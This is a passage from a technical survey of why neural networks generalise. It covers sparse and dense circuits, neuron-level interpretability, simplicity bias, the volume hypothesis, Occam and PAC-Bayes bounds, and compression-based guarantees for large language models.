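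Most of the connections are easy to remove, but the remaining circuit is still not small. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample were helpful on average, which implies tens of millions of helpful connections in a one-layer model. The Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that the same computation might look sparser if described with different features. For instance, a single rule about parts of speech might replace thousands of links between individual words.

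The model was trained without weight decay, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a penalty would reduce interference. A penalty on the original weights couldn't target one bad connection, because each connection is a product of weights that also affect many other connections.

### Do sparse and dense models use the same mechanisms?

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model to find out whether sparse models can help explain dense ones. They added a bridge before every attention and MLP layer to convert each model's activations into the other's. During training, they also ran hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and trained these to match the dense model's predictions.

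The researchers then changed one understandable channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In the first experiment, the channel tracked whether a string opened with a single or double quote. Changing its value from double to single sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. In the second, the channel tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon. Changing it also had the expected effect, but the effect was weaker.

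The bridges show that the two models can represent some of the same information at matching points. They are weaker evidence that the models compute it in the same way, because training forced the sparse model's activations to translate into the dense model's. Two networks could represent the quote type but compute it through different connections. The experiments also covered only two features in one four-layer dense model, and Gao and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

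Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons in dense models are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits directly through the neurons. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that translate a model's activations into a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Many researchers study them because they believe the neurons in dense models are too tangled to read. That belief was also part of the motivation for sparse training, so the finding bears on the case for it.

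*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went further and argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for many puzzling neurons. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job in Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-weight language model. Another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

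Neurons can look more tangled than they are, partly because earlier studies mostly examined which inputs activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron raises the probability of "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

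Readable neurons don't necessarily make small circuits. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons of a 35-billion-weight mixture of experts, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same limit on the loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if we could describe every neuron, fully explaining one prediction by a large model would still involve a very large number of them.

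The difficulty may lie more in the connections than in the neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a model near its full capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The interference weight from "IN" to "utions" fits this view, since it runs through the residual stream without passing through any neuron. The short-story results also fit, since far fewer single weights had reliable descriptions in the dense model than in the sparse one.

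If this is right, the main benefit of sparse training is simpler wiring between neurons, many of which would have been readable without it. Sparse and dense models could then represent many of the same concepts but connect them differently. The circuit condensation results make this more plausible, because the same behaviour can run through far fewer connections after a small change to the weights. A direct test would trace one behaviour through the neurons of a dense model and a bridged sparse model, then check whether cutting corresponding connections causes the same errors in both.

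## Simplicity bias that arises without any penalty

Networks often generalise without weight decay or forced sparsity, as Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers did. A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to favour simple functions over complex ones that fit equally well. Researchers use the term for three different claims:

- Most random settings of the weights compute simple functions, even before training.
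- Training learns simple patterns before complex ones.
- Training ends at a simple function, out of all those that fit the data.

Each claim can be true without the others. For example, networks that grok modular addition first memorise the training answers and end with a short rule, so they fit the claim about where training ends better than the claim about learning order.

### Measuring simplicity

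In theory, the best measure of a function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, but no algorithm can find this length in general. Researchers therefore use substitutes:

- **Lempel-Ziv complexity** applies to a function's outputs written as a string of n bits. It cuts the string into words, each the shortest piece that has not appeared earlier, and counts any remainder as a word. The complexity is log₂ n times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards.
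- **Sensitivity** is how often a small change to the input changes the output.
- **Frequency** is how fast the output oscillates as the input changes.

These measures can disagree even on very short strings. Suppose two functions give the outputs 01010101 and 00010111 for the inputs 0 to 7:

| Measure | 01010101 | 00010111 |
|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 9 | 12 |
| Output changes from one number to the next | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
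| Share of single-bit flips that change the output | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Lempel-Ziv splits the first string into three words (0, 1, 010101) and the second into four (0, 001, 011, 1), so it ranks the first as simpler. But the first string has the highest possible frequency, since it changes at every step. If we instead write the inputs as three bits and flip one bit at a time, the first string is less sensitive than the second, because it copies the last bit while the second takes a majority vote of all three. Sensitivity therefore depends on which inputs we treat as neighbours.

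*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures the complexity of an image classifier by adding up the changes in its output along a straight line from one training image to another. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) object in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* that such measures can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. For example, doubling every logit doubles the total change but leaves every predicted class the same.

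Chang and colleagues instead compare a model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail in images. They tested this on CLIP, which matches images with text. When they made its activation functions smoother, the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while a version of the older measure stayed at 0.31 to 0.32. However, their ratio concerns frequencies in the image, which differ from the frequency of the function itself.

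### Functions computed by random weights

An architecture defines a map from weight settings to functions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied how evenly this map spreads weight settings over functions. Their main network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one binary output. There are 128 possible input combinations and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can express almost all of them.

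Across 10 billion random weight settings, some functions appeared many times. If every function were equally likely, almost certainly none would have repeated. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), or about 1% for the most common one. All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and other complexity measures gave similar results.

The pattern matches a bound from algorithmic information theory, the study of program length:

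P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b are constants for the network. The bound describes the form any bias must take but does not prove that a network is biased. The evidence for that comes from the sampling.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias helps trained networks, which sampling random ones does not show. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, they weakened the bias and measured the effect on generalisation. They used ten-layer networks with the tanh activation function, which flattens out for large inputs, and drew the initial weights from a bell curve of width σ. With a larger σ, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so random networks compute more complex functions. In ReLU networks, changing σ barely affects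 the bias.

The networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fit them perfectly, and were then tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with σ = 8 made far more errors than networks with σ = 1. When the target was very complex, both did poorly. The networks with σ = 1 usually found functions simpler than the target, and those with σ = 8 usually found more complex ones.

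Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias was still too weak to offset the number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has probability 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely, which is roughly what Mingard and colleagues found at σ = 1. If the probability were 2^(−0.8K) instead, functions of complexity 100 would together be about 65,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

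Changing the initial weights also changes the course of training, so the weaker bias may not be the only cause of the extra errors. But Mingard and colleagues could predict the main trends without any trained network. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by an estimate of how likely functions at that level were to fit the training data. These predictions broadly matched the complexity of the functions that training found, at both values of σ. A larger σ also led to worse generalisation on photographs and handwritten digits. They stopped training at the first perfect fit, so the results do not cover later changes such as grokking.

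### What networks learn first

A network trained on the curve sin x + sin 20x usually learns the slow wave long before the fast one. Researchers call this spectral bias, after a 2019 paper by Rahaman and colleagues. A rough explanation is that changing one weight tends to move the outputs for neighbouring inputs in the same direction. Errors from missing the slow wave have the same sign over long stretches of inputs, so their gradients add up, while errors from missing the fast wave keep switching sign, so their gradients largely cancel.

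A similar order appears in linear networks with two layers, where we can calculate it exactly. As in the discussion of low rank, we can split such a network into independent channels. Let a be a channel's current strength and s the strength it needs to fit the data. If both layers start with small, balanced weights, gradient flow gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

A weak channel grows slowly at first because its growth is proportional to its current strength, a. Suppose two channels start at a = 0.001 and need to reach strengths of 4 and 1. The first is halfway to its target at t = 1.0, when the second is still below 0.01. The second gets halfway only at t = 3.5. The rank of the solution therefore rises one step at a time.

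This order depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, a faster optimiser that the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 adopted. Muon rescales each update so that all its channels have about the same strength. In a simplified version of Muon, all channels grow together as t² from the start, and each stops when it reaches its own s. The weaker channel in the example therefore finishes first, at t = 1, and the stronger one finishes at t = 2.

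Gradient descent also does not always learn the most easily described feature first. Dragutinović and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position identified the digit. The position of a pixel is easier to describe than the shape of a digit, yet SGD relied on the shape alone for much longer than Muon did. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage on digits without the pixel. They attribute this to the relative strength of the two features, as with the channels.

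The amount of data can also affect which pattern a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as sending a message made up of a rule and corrections for its errors, as Hinton and van Camp did. Suppose one rule takes 20 bits to describe but is wrong on 10% of examples, and another takes 500 bits but is always right. Correcting the first rule adds about 0.47 bits per example, so the second gives a shorter message once there are more than about 1,000 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features that networks relied on changed in the order the theory predicts as the amount of training data increased. This order is across networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas spectral bias concerns the order of learning within one training run.

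### Architecture or optimiser

If most of the weight settings that fit the data generalise well, training needs no special preference for simple functions. Chiang and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as the volume hypothesis, which *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) quotes as "good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes" in the space of weights. Chiang's group tested it by drawing random weights until a network fit the training data, a method called guess-and-check. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent.

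*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found a flaw in this comparison. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, guess-and-check reached an average test accuracy of 82.8% and SGD reached 83.6%. But SGD started with weights so large that the logits were large too. The loss and its gradient therefore almost vanished as soon as the network classified the training images correctly, and learning nearly stopped. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check did no better than before. SGD also improved nearly all the networks that guess-and-check had found.

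Peleg and Hein also varied the networks' width and depth. Extra width helped SGD but not guess-and-check, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Extra depth generally hurt guess-and-check and either hurt SGD or made no difference, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Guess-and-check limited them to at most 32 training images, because a random function has only a one in 4 billion chance of getting 32 yes-or-no labels right.

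Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 600 images in ten classes. They used networks whose weights are each +1 or −1, so that the number of possible networks is finite. Their method changes a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The size of this reduction for each combination eventually gives an estimate of how many networks have that combination. They used these estimates to find the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images.

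The table shows this accuracy for their basic architecture, together with the accuracy that gradient descent reached:

| Images | Number used for training | Random weights | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
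| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks with more data. This could explain why Peleg and Hein found a large advantage with little data, while another study with more data supported the volume hypothesis. There were exceptions, such as a deeper network trained on digits, where the advantage fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6.

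The choice of measure also matters, because the largest possible gap in accuracy shrinks as both methods improve. With 30 training images of digits, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, but with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It is unclear whether gradient descent's advantage would disappear with much more data, or whether the results apply to networks with ordinary weights.

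There is also a theoretical reason why random fits can generalise. If a small network can explain the data, a large network can contain it in a huge number of ways, because many of the remaining weights can vary without much effect on the output. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version of this for deep ReLU networks. They take a network of width W and depth D and draw its weights uniformly from all the settings within a fixed range that fit n examples. If a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the error rate is at most about

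wdWD/n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. A network with a width of 1,000 and a depth of 10 has about 10 million weights. If a network with a width of 10 and a depth of 3 explains the data, wdWD is only 300,000. The bound is still large, but it grows with W rather than with the total number of weights, which grows with W².

General conclusions about width and depth are hard to draw. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) that when the model is a product of matrices, guess-and-check generalises worse with more width and better with more depth. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, random networks usually did better with more width, and depth had mixed effects. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the volume hypothesis can be true even if each region of good solutions is small, as long as there are enough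 such regions.

Other researchers have changed the architecture and kept gradient descent. Teney and colleagues describe earlier work that traced much of the simplicity bias to ReLU activation functions. To find out when this bias helps, they used an algorithm to design new activation functions from about 50 adjustable points. The algorithm repeatedly trained a network with a fixed function, then adjusted the function to improve performance on held-out data.

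For image classification, the new activation functions were barely better than ReLU, and those that started as ReLU ended up close to GELU, a popular smooth variant. But on regression tasks and tabular data, they improved accuracy by making the networks compute more complex functions. On arithmetic tasks, they could eliminate grokking. This shows that the best amount of simplicity bias depends on the task. But the results don't fully separate the effects of the architecture from those of the optimiser, because changing the activation function also changes the gradients.

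Dragutinović and colleagues instead kept the architecture fixed and changed the optimiser. Their linear network had to apply the same rule to the numbers 1 to 4, with seven formats for the input and seven for the output. Each format had its own layer, and all shared a middle layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of formats. SGD produced a middle layer with a rank of about 4 that worked for all 49. The simplified version of Muon fitted the 14 training combinations perfectly too, but its middle layer had a much higher rank and worked poorly on the other 35.

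Both the architecture and the optimiser therefore affect which function a network ends up with. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, random weights that fit 16 images already did much better than the 50% expected from chance, and we can credit that gain to the architecture. The further rise from 83% to 96% came from SGD. Mingard and colleagues similarly separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others, and they offer simplicity bias in random networks as an answer only to the first.

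### Simple functions and compact weights

A network can compute a simple function without small or sparse weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew weights at random from a continuous range, so the weights were almost never exactly zero, yet many of the networks computed very simple functions. The weights can also be arbitrarily large, since scaling them all up by the same factor doesn't change the predictions of a ReLU classifier without biases.

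Small weights don't guarantee a simple function either. A classifier of this kind that has memorised 1,000 random labels would still reproduce them if we divided all its weights by 100.

Sparse weights can produce a function that oscillates very fast. For x between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons can compute

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If we feed the result into the same pair of neurons again, the graph has two peaks, and after ten layers it has 512. This takes only about 50 nonzero weights and biases, however wide the network is. By frequency or sensitivity, the function is very complex, but its description is short, since the formula and the number of layers specify it completely.

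Sparsity is more closely related to description length. We can describe any network by listing its architecture and the positions and values of its nonzero weights, so a network with few nonzero weights, each stored with few digits, always computes a function with a fairly short description. But a network with millions of nonzero weights can also compute a function with a short description, so evidence that a trained network has learned a simple function does not show that its circuit is small enough for a person to follow.

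## Whether compact solutions generalise, and why

The usual argument that compact networks should do well on new data has three premises:

1. Training finds solutions with a small norm or few nonzero weights.
2. Such solutions have short descriptions.
3. Solutions that fit the training data and have short descriptions predict new data well.

Weight decay and sparse training favour compact solutions, although the usual amount of decay often has only a weak effect in large models. The link between small norms and short descriptions rests on recent theorems about idealised networks. We begin with the link between short descriptions and good predictions because it has a short, general proof.

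### Short descriptions and test error

Suppose we choose a code that gives each function a name made of zeros and ones, so that no name is the beginning of another. We must choose the code before we see the training data. If the n training examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the code satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

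Here L is the length of the function's name in bits, and test error means the expected error on new examples from the same source. This is an Occam bound, in the form that Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proves a tighter version for functions that make no training errors:

test error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

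With 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the two bounds give:

| Length of description | Largest gap between test and training error | Largest test error after a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8.3 percentage points | 1.4% |
| 10,000 bits | 26 percentage points | 14% |
| 50,000 bits | 59 percentage points | 69% |

The guarantee for 50,000 bits is useless in a task with two equally common answers, where random guessing is wrong only half the time.

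The proof works by counting. A function that is wrong on 1.4% of new examples has a chance of less than 10⁻³⁰⁶ of getting all 50,000 random examples right. There are only about 10³⁰¹ names of 1,000 bits, so it is very unlikely that any function with such a name is this inaccurate and still fits the data by luck.

The bound is useless for a network that stores its training answers. Storing n yes-or-no labels takes n bits, so the description grows in proportion to the training set and the bound on the gap never falls below 58 percentage points. In Nanda and colleagues' addition task, a table of 3,830 answers takes about 26,000 bits, and the bound on its test error is above 100%. If we could describe the trigonometric rule in 500 bits, its bound would be about 9%.

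The bound also can't explain why some networks fit wrong labels and still generalise, as Doshi and colleagues' networks did. If 5,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, just recording which ones takes about 23,000 bits, and the largest gap the bound allows rises to 40 points. A useful guarantee is possible only for the generalising part of such a network, if we can separate it from the rest.

### From small norms to short programs

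If weights can take any value, a small norm tells us little about description length. A network with 100 weights of 0.5 has a squared norm of 25, but so does one with 10,000 weights of 0.05. Now suppose every weight must be a multiple of 0.5. Each nonzero weight then adds at least 0.25 to the squared norm, so a squared norm of 25 allows at most 100 nonzero weights. In general, if q is the spacing between allowed values,

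number of nonzero weights ≤ ‖w‖²/q².

The two sides are equal when every nonzero weight is q or −q. With fixed precision, the norm therefore acts much like L0, the count of nonzero weights.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on this to link the norm to program length. The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layers over and over while their memory grows, and can therefore run any program. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Musat proved that the smallest possible value of ‖w‖²/q² for a network computing the function grows as

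K / log₂ K,

in the sense that the ratio of the two approaches 1 as K increases. The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks:

- **From network to program:** List the nonzero weights. If there are m of them, each needs about log₂ m bits for its position and a fixed number of bits for its value, so the program has about m log₂ m bits.
- **From program to network:** Store the program in the *positions* of the nonzero weights in a large, mostly empty matrix. The network reads the matrix one entry at a time and then runs the program. Because each nonzero weight could be in many places, its position stores about log₂ K bits.

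We have no reason to think the formula holds for a 1,000-bit function (K = 1,000), where it gives about 100 weights. The matrix sizes in Musat's proof make sense only for programs longer than about 65,000 bits. For a program of a million bits, the matrix needs about 375,000 nonzero weights, whereas the formula gives 50,000. Other constructions might need fewer, but the theorem only describes what happens as K becomes very large.

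Musat also derives an Occam bound that depends on the norm but not on the network's size. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so we can't use it to calculate a guarantee for a particular network.

Other gaps between the theorem and practice are larger. The theorem compares the smallest norms any network could have, but does not address whether training finds them. Since no algorithm can find the shortest program in general, no training method can always reach them. Most networks also have a fixed number of layers and no loop, although a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering gains a similar ability.

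The inequality also assumes evenly spaced weights, but common number formats have much finer spacing near zero. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the smallest ordinary positive number is about 10⁻³⁸. With q that small, a norm of 1 would allow up to 10⁷⁶ nonzero weights, so the inequality puts no useful limit on their number.

The theorem doesn't obviously extend to random networks either. Musat showed that as looped networks with independently drawn weights get larger, either networks with small norms become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever produce an output. The simplicity bias of random networks without loops may therefore have a different cause.

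### Circuit size in networks without loops

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) connects weights to the size of binary circuits. These are built from AND, OR and NOT gates, and differ from the circuits researchers find inside trained networks. A short program can run for a very long time, but a binary circuit needs a separate gate for every operation, so a small circuit is both short to describe and quick to run.

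Jacot studies ResNets, networks in which each layer adds its output to a running total. The basic measure of complexity, R, is an L1 norm that multiplies each weight by how strongly the output responds to changes in it, so even a large weight adds little to R if changing it barely affects the output.

A rough calculation shows why R is related to circuit size. If we remove connections at random, but make the more important ones more likely to stay, we can keep about R²/ε² of them and change the output by only about ε. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whether the network started with a million or a billion. Jacot needed a more complicated version of R to prove this rigorously. For the converse, Jacot combines a series of increasingly accurate circuits into one ResNet with limited R.

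The two directions don't match exactly, so minimising the measure only guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 gates are enough, the guarantee allows about a million, ignoring constants. It covers functions for which making the error ten times smaller can take over 100 times as many gates. Jacot infers from published error rates that language modelling is far into this range.

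Jacot's theorem applies to a more familiar kind of network than Musat's, but it uses a different norm from the one weight decay penalises. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note that it is unclear whether practical training methods minimise Jacot's norm.

### Changing the norm without changing the function

Rescaling the layers of a bias-free ReLU network can change its norm without changing its output. If three layers each have a squared norm of 1, multiplying the weights of two by 10 and those of the third by 0.01 raises the total from 3 to about 200. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this kind of rescaling to challenge the idea that flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, explain generalisation. They showed that networks computing the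 same function can have arbitrarily sharp minima. The same objection applies to explaining generalisation by the norm, since networks that compute the same function generalise equally well.

One reply is to use the minimum norm a network needs to compute the function, as Musat's theorem does. Rescaling can't change this minimum. Weight decay also removes much of the freedom to rescale by balancing the weights of successive layers.

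Shrinking all of a classifier's layers together lowers its norm without changing its answers. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) therefore stresses that a norm means little unless we relate it to the scale of the output, such as the gap between the correct answer's score and the next highest. The circuit efficiency account already relates norm to output scale.

These replies work less well for networks with normalisation layers. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, proved that if weight scale has no effect on the output, every training run with a constant learning rate and weight decay has an equivalent run with an exponentially growing learning rate and a changing decay. The two runs make the same predictions at every step, but measures based on weight size can differ between them by orders of magnitude.

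We could instead choose a measure that rescaling doesn't affect, such as the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another, based on the curvature of the loss. It also points out that measures unaffected by rescaling can still differ in how closely they track generalisation.

### Norms as predictors of test error

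If a small norm explains generalisation, we might expect networks with smaller norms to generalise better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on more than 10,000 image classifiers in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven settings, including width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, and trained every network to the same training loss. They checked whether each of 40 complexity measures ranked the networks in the same order as the gap between training and test error.

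Overall rankings can mislead because one setting may affect both the measure and the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting. They calculated that a measure based only on depth would score 0.36 in the overall ranking, where 1 is perfect, but 0.11 in the controlled comparison.

Many norm-based measures predicted generalisation poorly, and some ranked the networks in the wrong order. One of the worst was the product of the layers' largest singular values. Measures of sharpness did best, despite Dinh and colleagues' objection.

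The path norm is also unreliable. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing, using different numbers of training images. With SGD, the path norm was about 100,000 for the smallest training set and fell steadily as they added images. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. When they lowered Adam's learning rate tenfold, it rose above 100,000 again, though the test error barely changed.

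Other measures vary too little between datasets. Zhang and Louis examined a well-regarded one from the PAC-Bayes family, which extends the Occam bound from single functions to probability distributions over functions. It depended less on the optimiser, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though these datasets were not equally difficult for the networks.

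So the norm of a trained network is a poor general guide to its test error. This is weaker evidence against the argument from description length, because the network's norm may be far above the smallest norm with which it could compute the same function, and the gap depends on the optimiser. But this defence makes the argument hard to test, since nobody can calculate the smallest norm for a realistic network.

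Measures based on the function a network computes predict generalisation better. Zhang and Louis had more success with the probability that a random network fits the training labels, an idea related to the bias of random networks. This probability ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked how fast the error fell with more data. But it doesn't depend on the training method, so it can't explain why networks trained with one optimiser generalise better than those trained with another.

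Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, estimate description length from the course of training. They divide the training data into 40 blocks of increasing size and proceed as follows:

1. Train the network on the blocks seen so far.
2. Count the bits needed to encode the labels of the next block, given the network's predictions.
3. Add that block to the training data and repeat.
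4. From the total, subtract the bits needed to encode all the labels with the final network.

The remaining bits, called the regret, can be interpreted as the cost of describing the network. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap in classification error, compared with 0.08 for an estimate of how much information the weights contain about the training data. On CIFAR-100, the regret again correlated strongly with the gap, except for three networks that strong weight decay had kept from fitting the data.

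The prediction is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about description length. Yang and colleagues score each block before the network has trained on it, so the regret includes something close to a running test error. We would expect a high correlation even if description length played no part. Their theorem for deterministic training doesn't resolve this, because its bound includes the number of bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set. That number alone is so large that the bound always allows an error on every test example.

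### Compressing language models

We can avoid norms by compressing a trained network into as few bits as possible and applying an Occam bound to the result. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first non-trivial guarantees of this kind for large language models, treating each document as one training example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that this leaves few examples, and that the models compressed enough to get a guarantee wrote poor text. It counted tokens instead and obtained guarantees for models with up to 70 billion weights.

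*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derived generalisation bounds that tighten as models grow. It studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation.

Most compression methods store each weight with fewer bits, so their codes still grow in proportion to the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues describe how to rebuild the model instead. They train a student model with the help of a teacher that learns from real text:

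1. The student generates candidate batches of text, using a known random seed.
2. The teacher selects one of them by a rule that makes the selected batch a random sample of the teacher's own output.
3. The code records the number of the selected candidate, and the student trains on that batch.

Anyone with the starting model, the seed and the recorded numbers can repeat the student's training exactly. If the student and teacher already agree, almost any candidate will do, so the number takes very few bits. The code's length therefore depends on how much the student learned, not on how many weights it has. Selecting the batches would take far too long in practice, but Qiu and colleagues can calculate the code's length without doing so.

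For models trained at the compute-optimal ratio, the code came to about 1 bit per weight, and less for larger models. The resulting bound was tighter than one from a hypothetical method that stores every weight in 4 bits with no loss of performance, and it tightened further with scale. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest after about one pass and then loosened, because the code grew faster than the training loss fell.

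These guarantees hold but are loose. At 1 bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the code takes only 0.05 bits per token. Even so, with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Qiu and colleagues' formula allows the test loss to exceed the training loss by more than 0.6. In single-pass training, however, D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no difference between the two losses.

The guarantees also apply only to the student, not the teacher, and the code still includes anything the student learned early and later forgot. However, Qiu and colleagues' code contains everything needed to rebuild the student. They point out that a regret like the one Yang and colleagues use is only an estimate, because nobody could reconstruct the network from those bits alone.

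More recently, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to language models that evaluate answers. Its tightest guarantees come from a form of the bound that earlier compression work on language models had not used.

This is the best evidence that large networks can learn functions with much shorter descriptions than their weights suggest, but it doesn't show that small norms or sparse weights are the reason. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, larger models reached the same loss with shorter codes even though they had more weights. Zhang and Louis warn that a tight bound may explain little, and argue that the tightest compression bound for image classifiers fails their tests too.

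### Simple in which language?

Description length depends on the language of the description. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Suppose we know that a function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which maps 0 to 0. But

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) modulo 19

also fits, and it maps 0 to 9. The first formula is shorter in ordinary notation, but in a language with a one-letter symbol for the second function, the second could be shorter. Past experience can't settle which language to use, because learning a language from past tasks is itself a learning problem, and many choices fit those tasks equally well.

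The standard reply is that the lengths of a function's shortest programs in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the languages. This constant matters little for very complex functions, but for a function with a 1,000-bit description, it could be larger than the description itself.

The Occam bound is a more useful reply because it holds for any description language we choose in advance. If the language is unsuitable, the functions that fit our data have long descriptions, so the guarantee is weak but still valid. However, we can't look at the trained network first and then invent a short description for it.

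Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring program length relative to everything a predictor can already access, such as software libraries and existing data. They prove that an ideal predictor that favours short programs in this sense can do much worse than another predictor only if the other's code contains extra information about the data. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would predict them better, but we have no way to write it now. The ideal predictor cannot be computed, and the evidence that AI systems approximate it is preliminary. For neural networks, the architecture and number format help determine which functions have compact weights, so choosing the language in which program length is measured is part of designing the network.

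### Simple functions and small classes

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* raises a deeper objection to explaining generalisation by simplicity. Classical learning theory proves that training and test error stay close if the learner chooses from a sufficiently inflexible class of functions. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the single function that a network learns. The paper finds no comparable proof for single functions, and argues that these appeals to simplicity rely on a substantive, unstated assumption.

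A class of functions can have few parameters and still be flexible. The functions sin(αx) have only one, α, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points where, however the points are divided between two labels, some value of α fits. The classical theory therefore gives this class no guarantee of generalisation. But it gives a small class of very complicated functions the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones.

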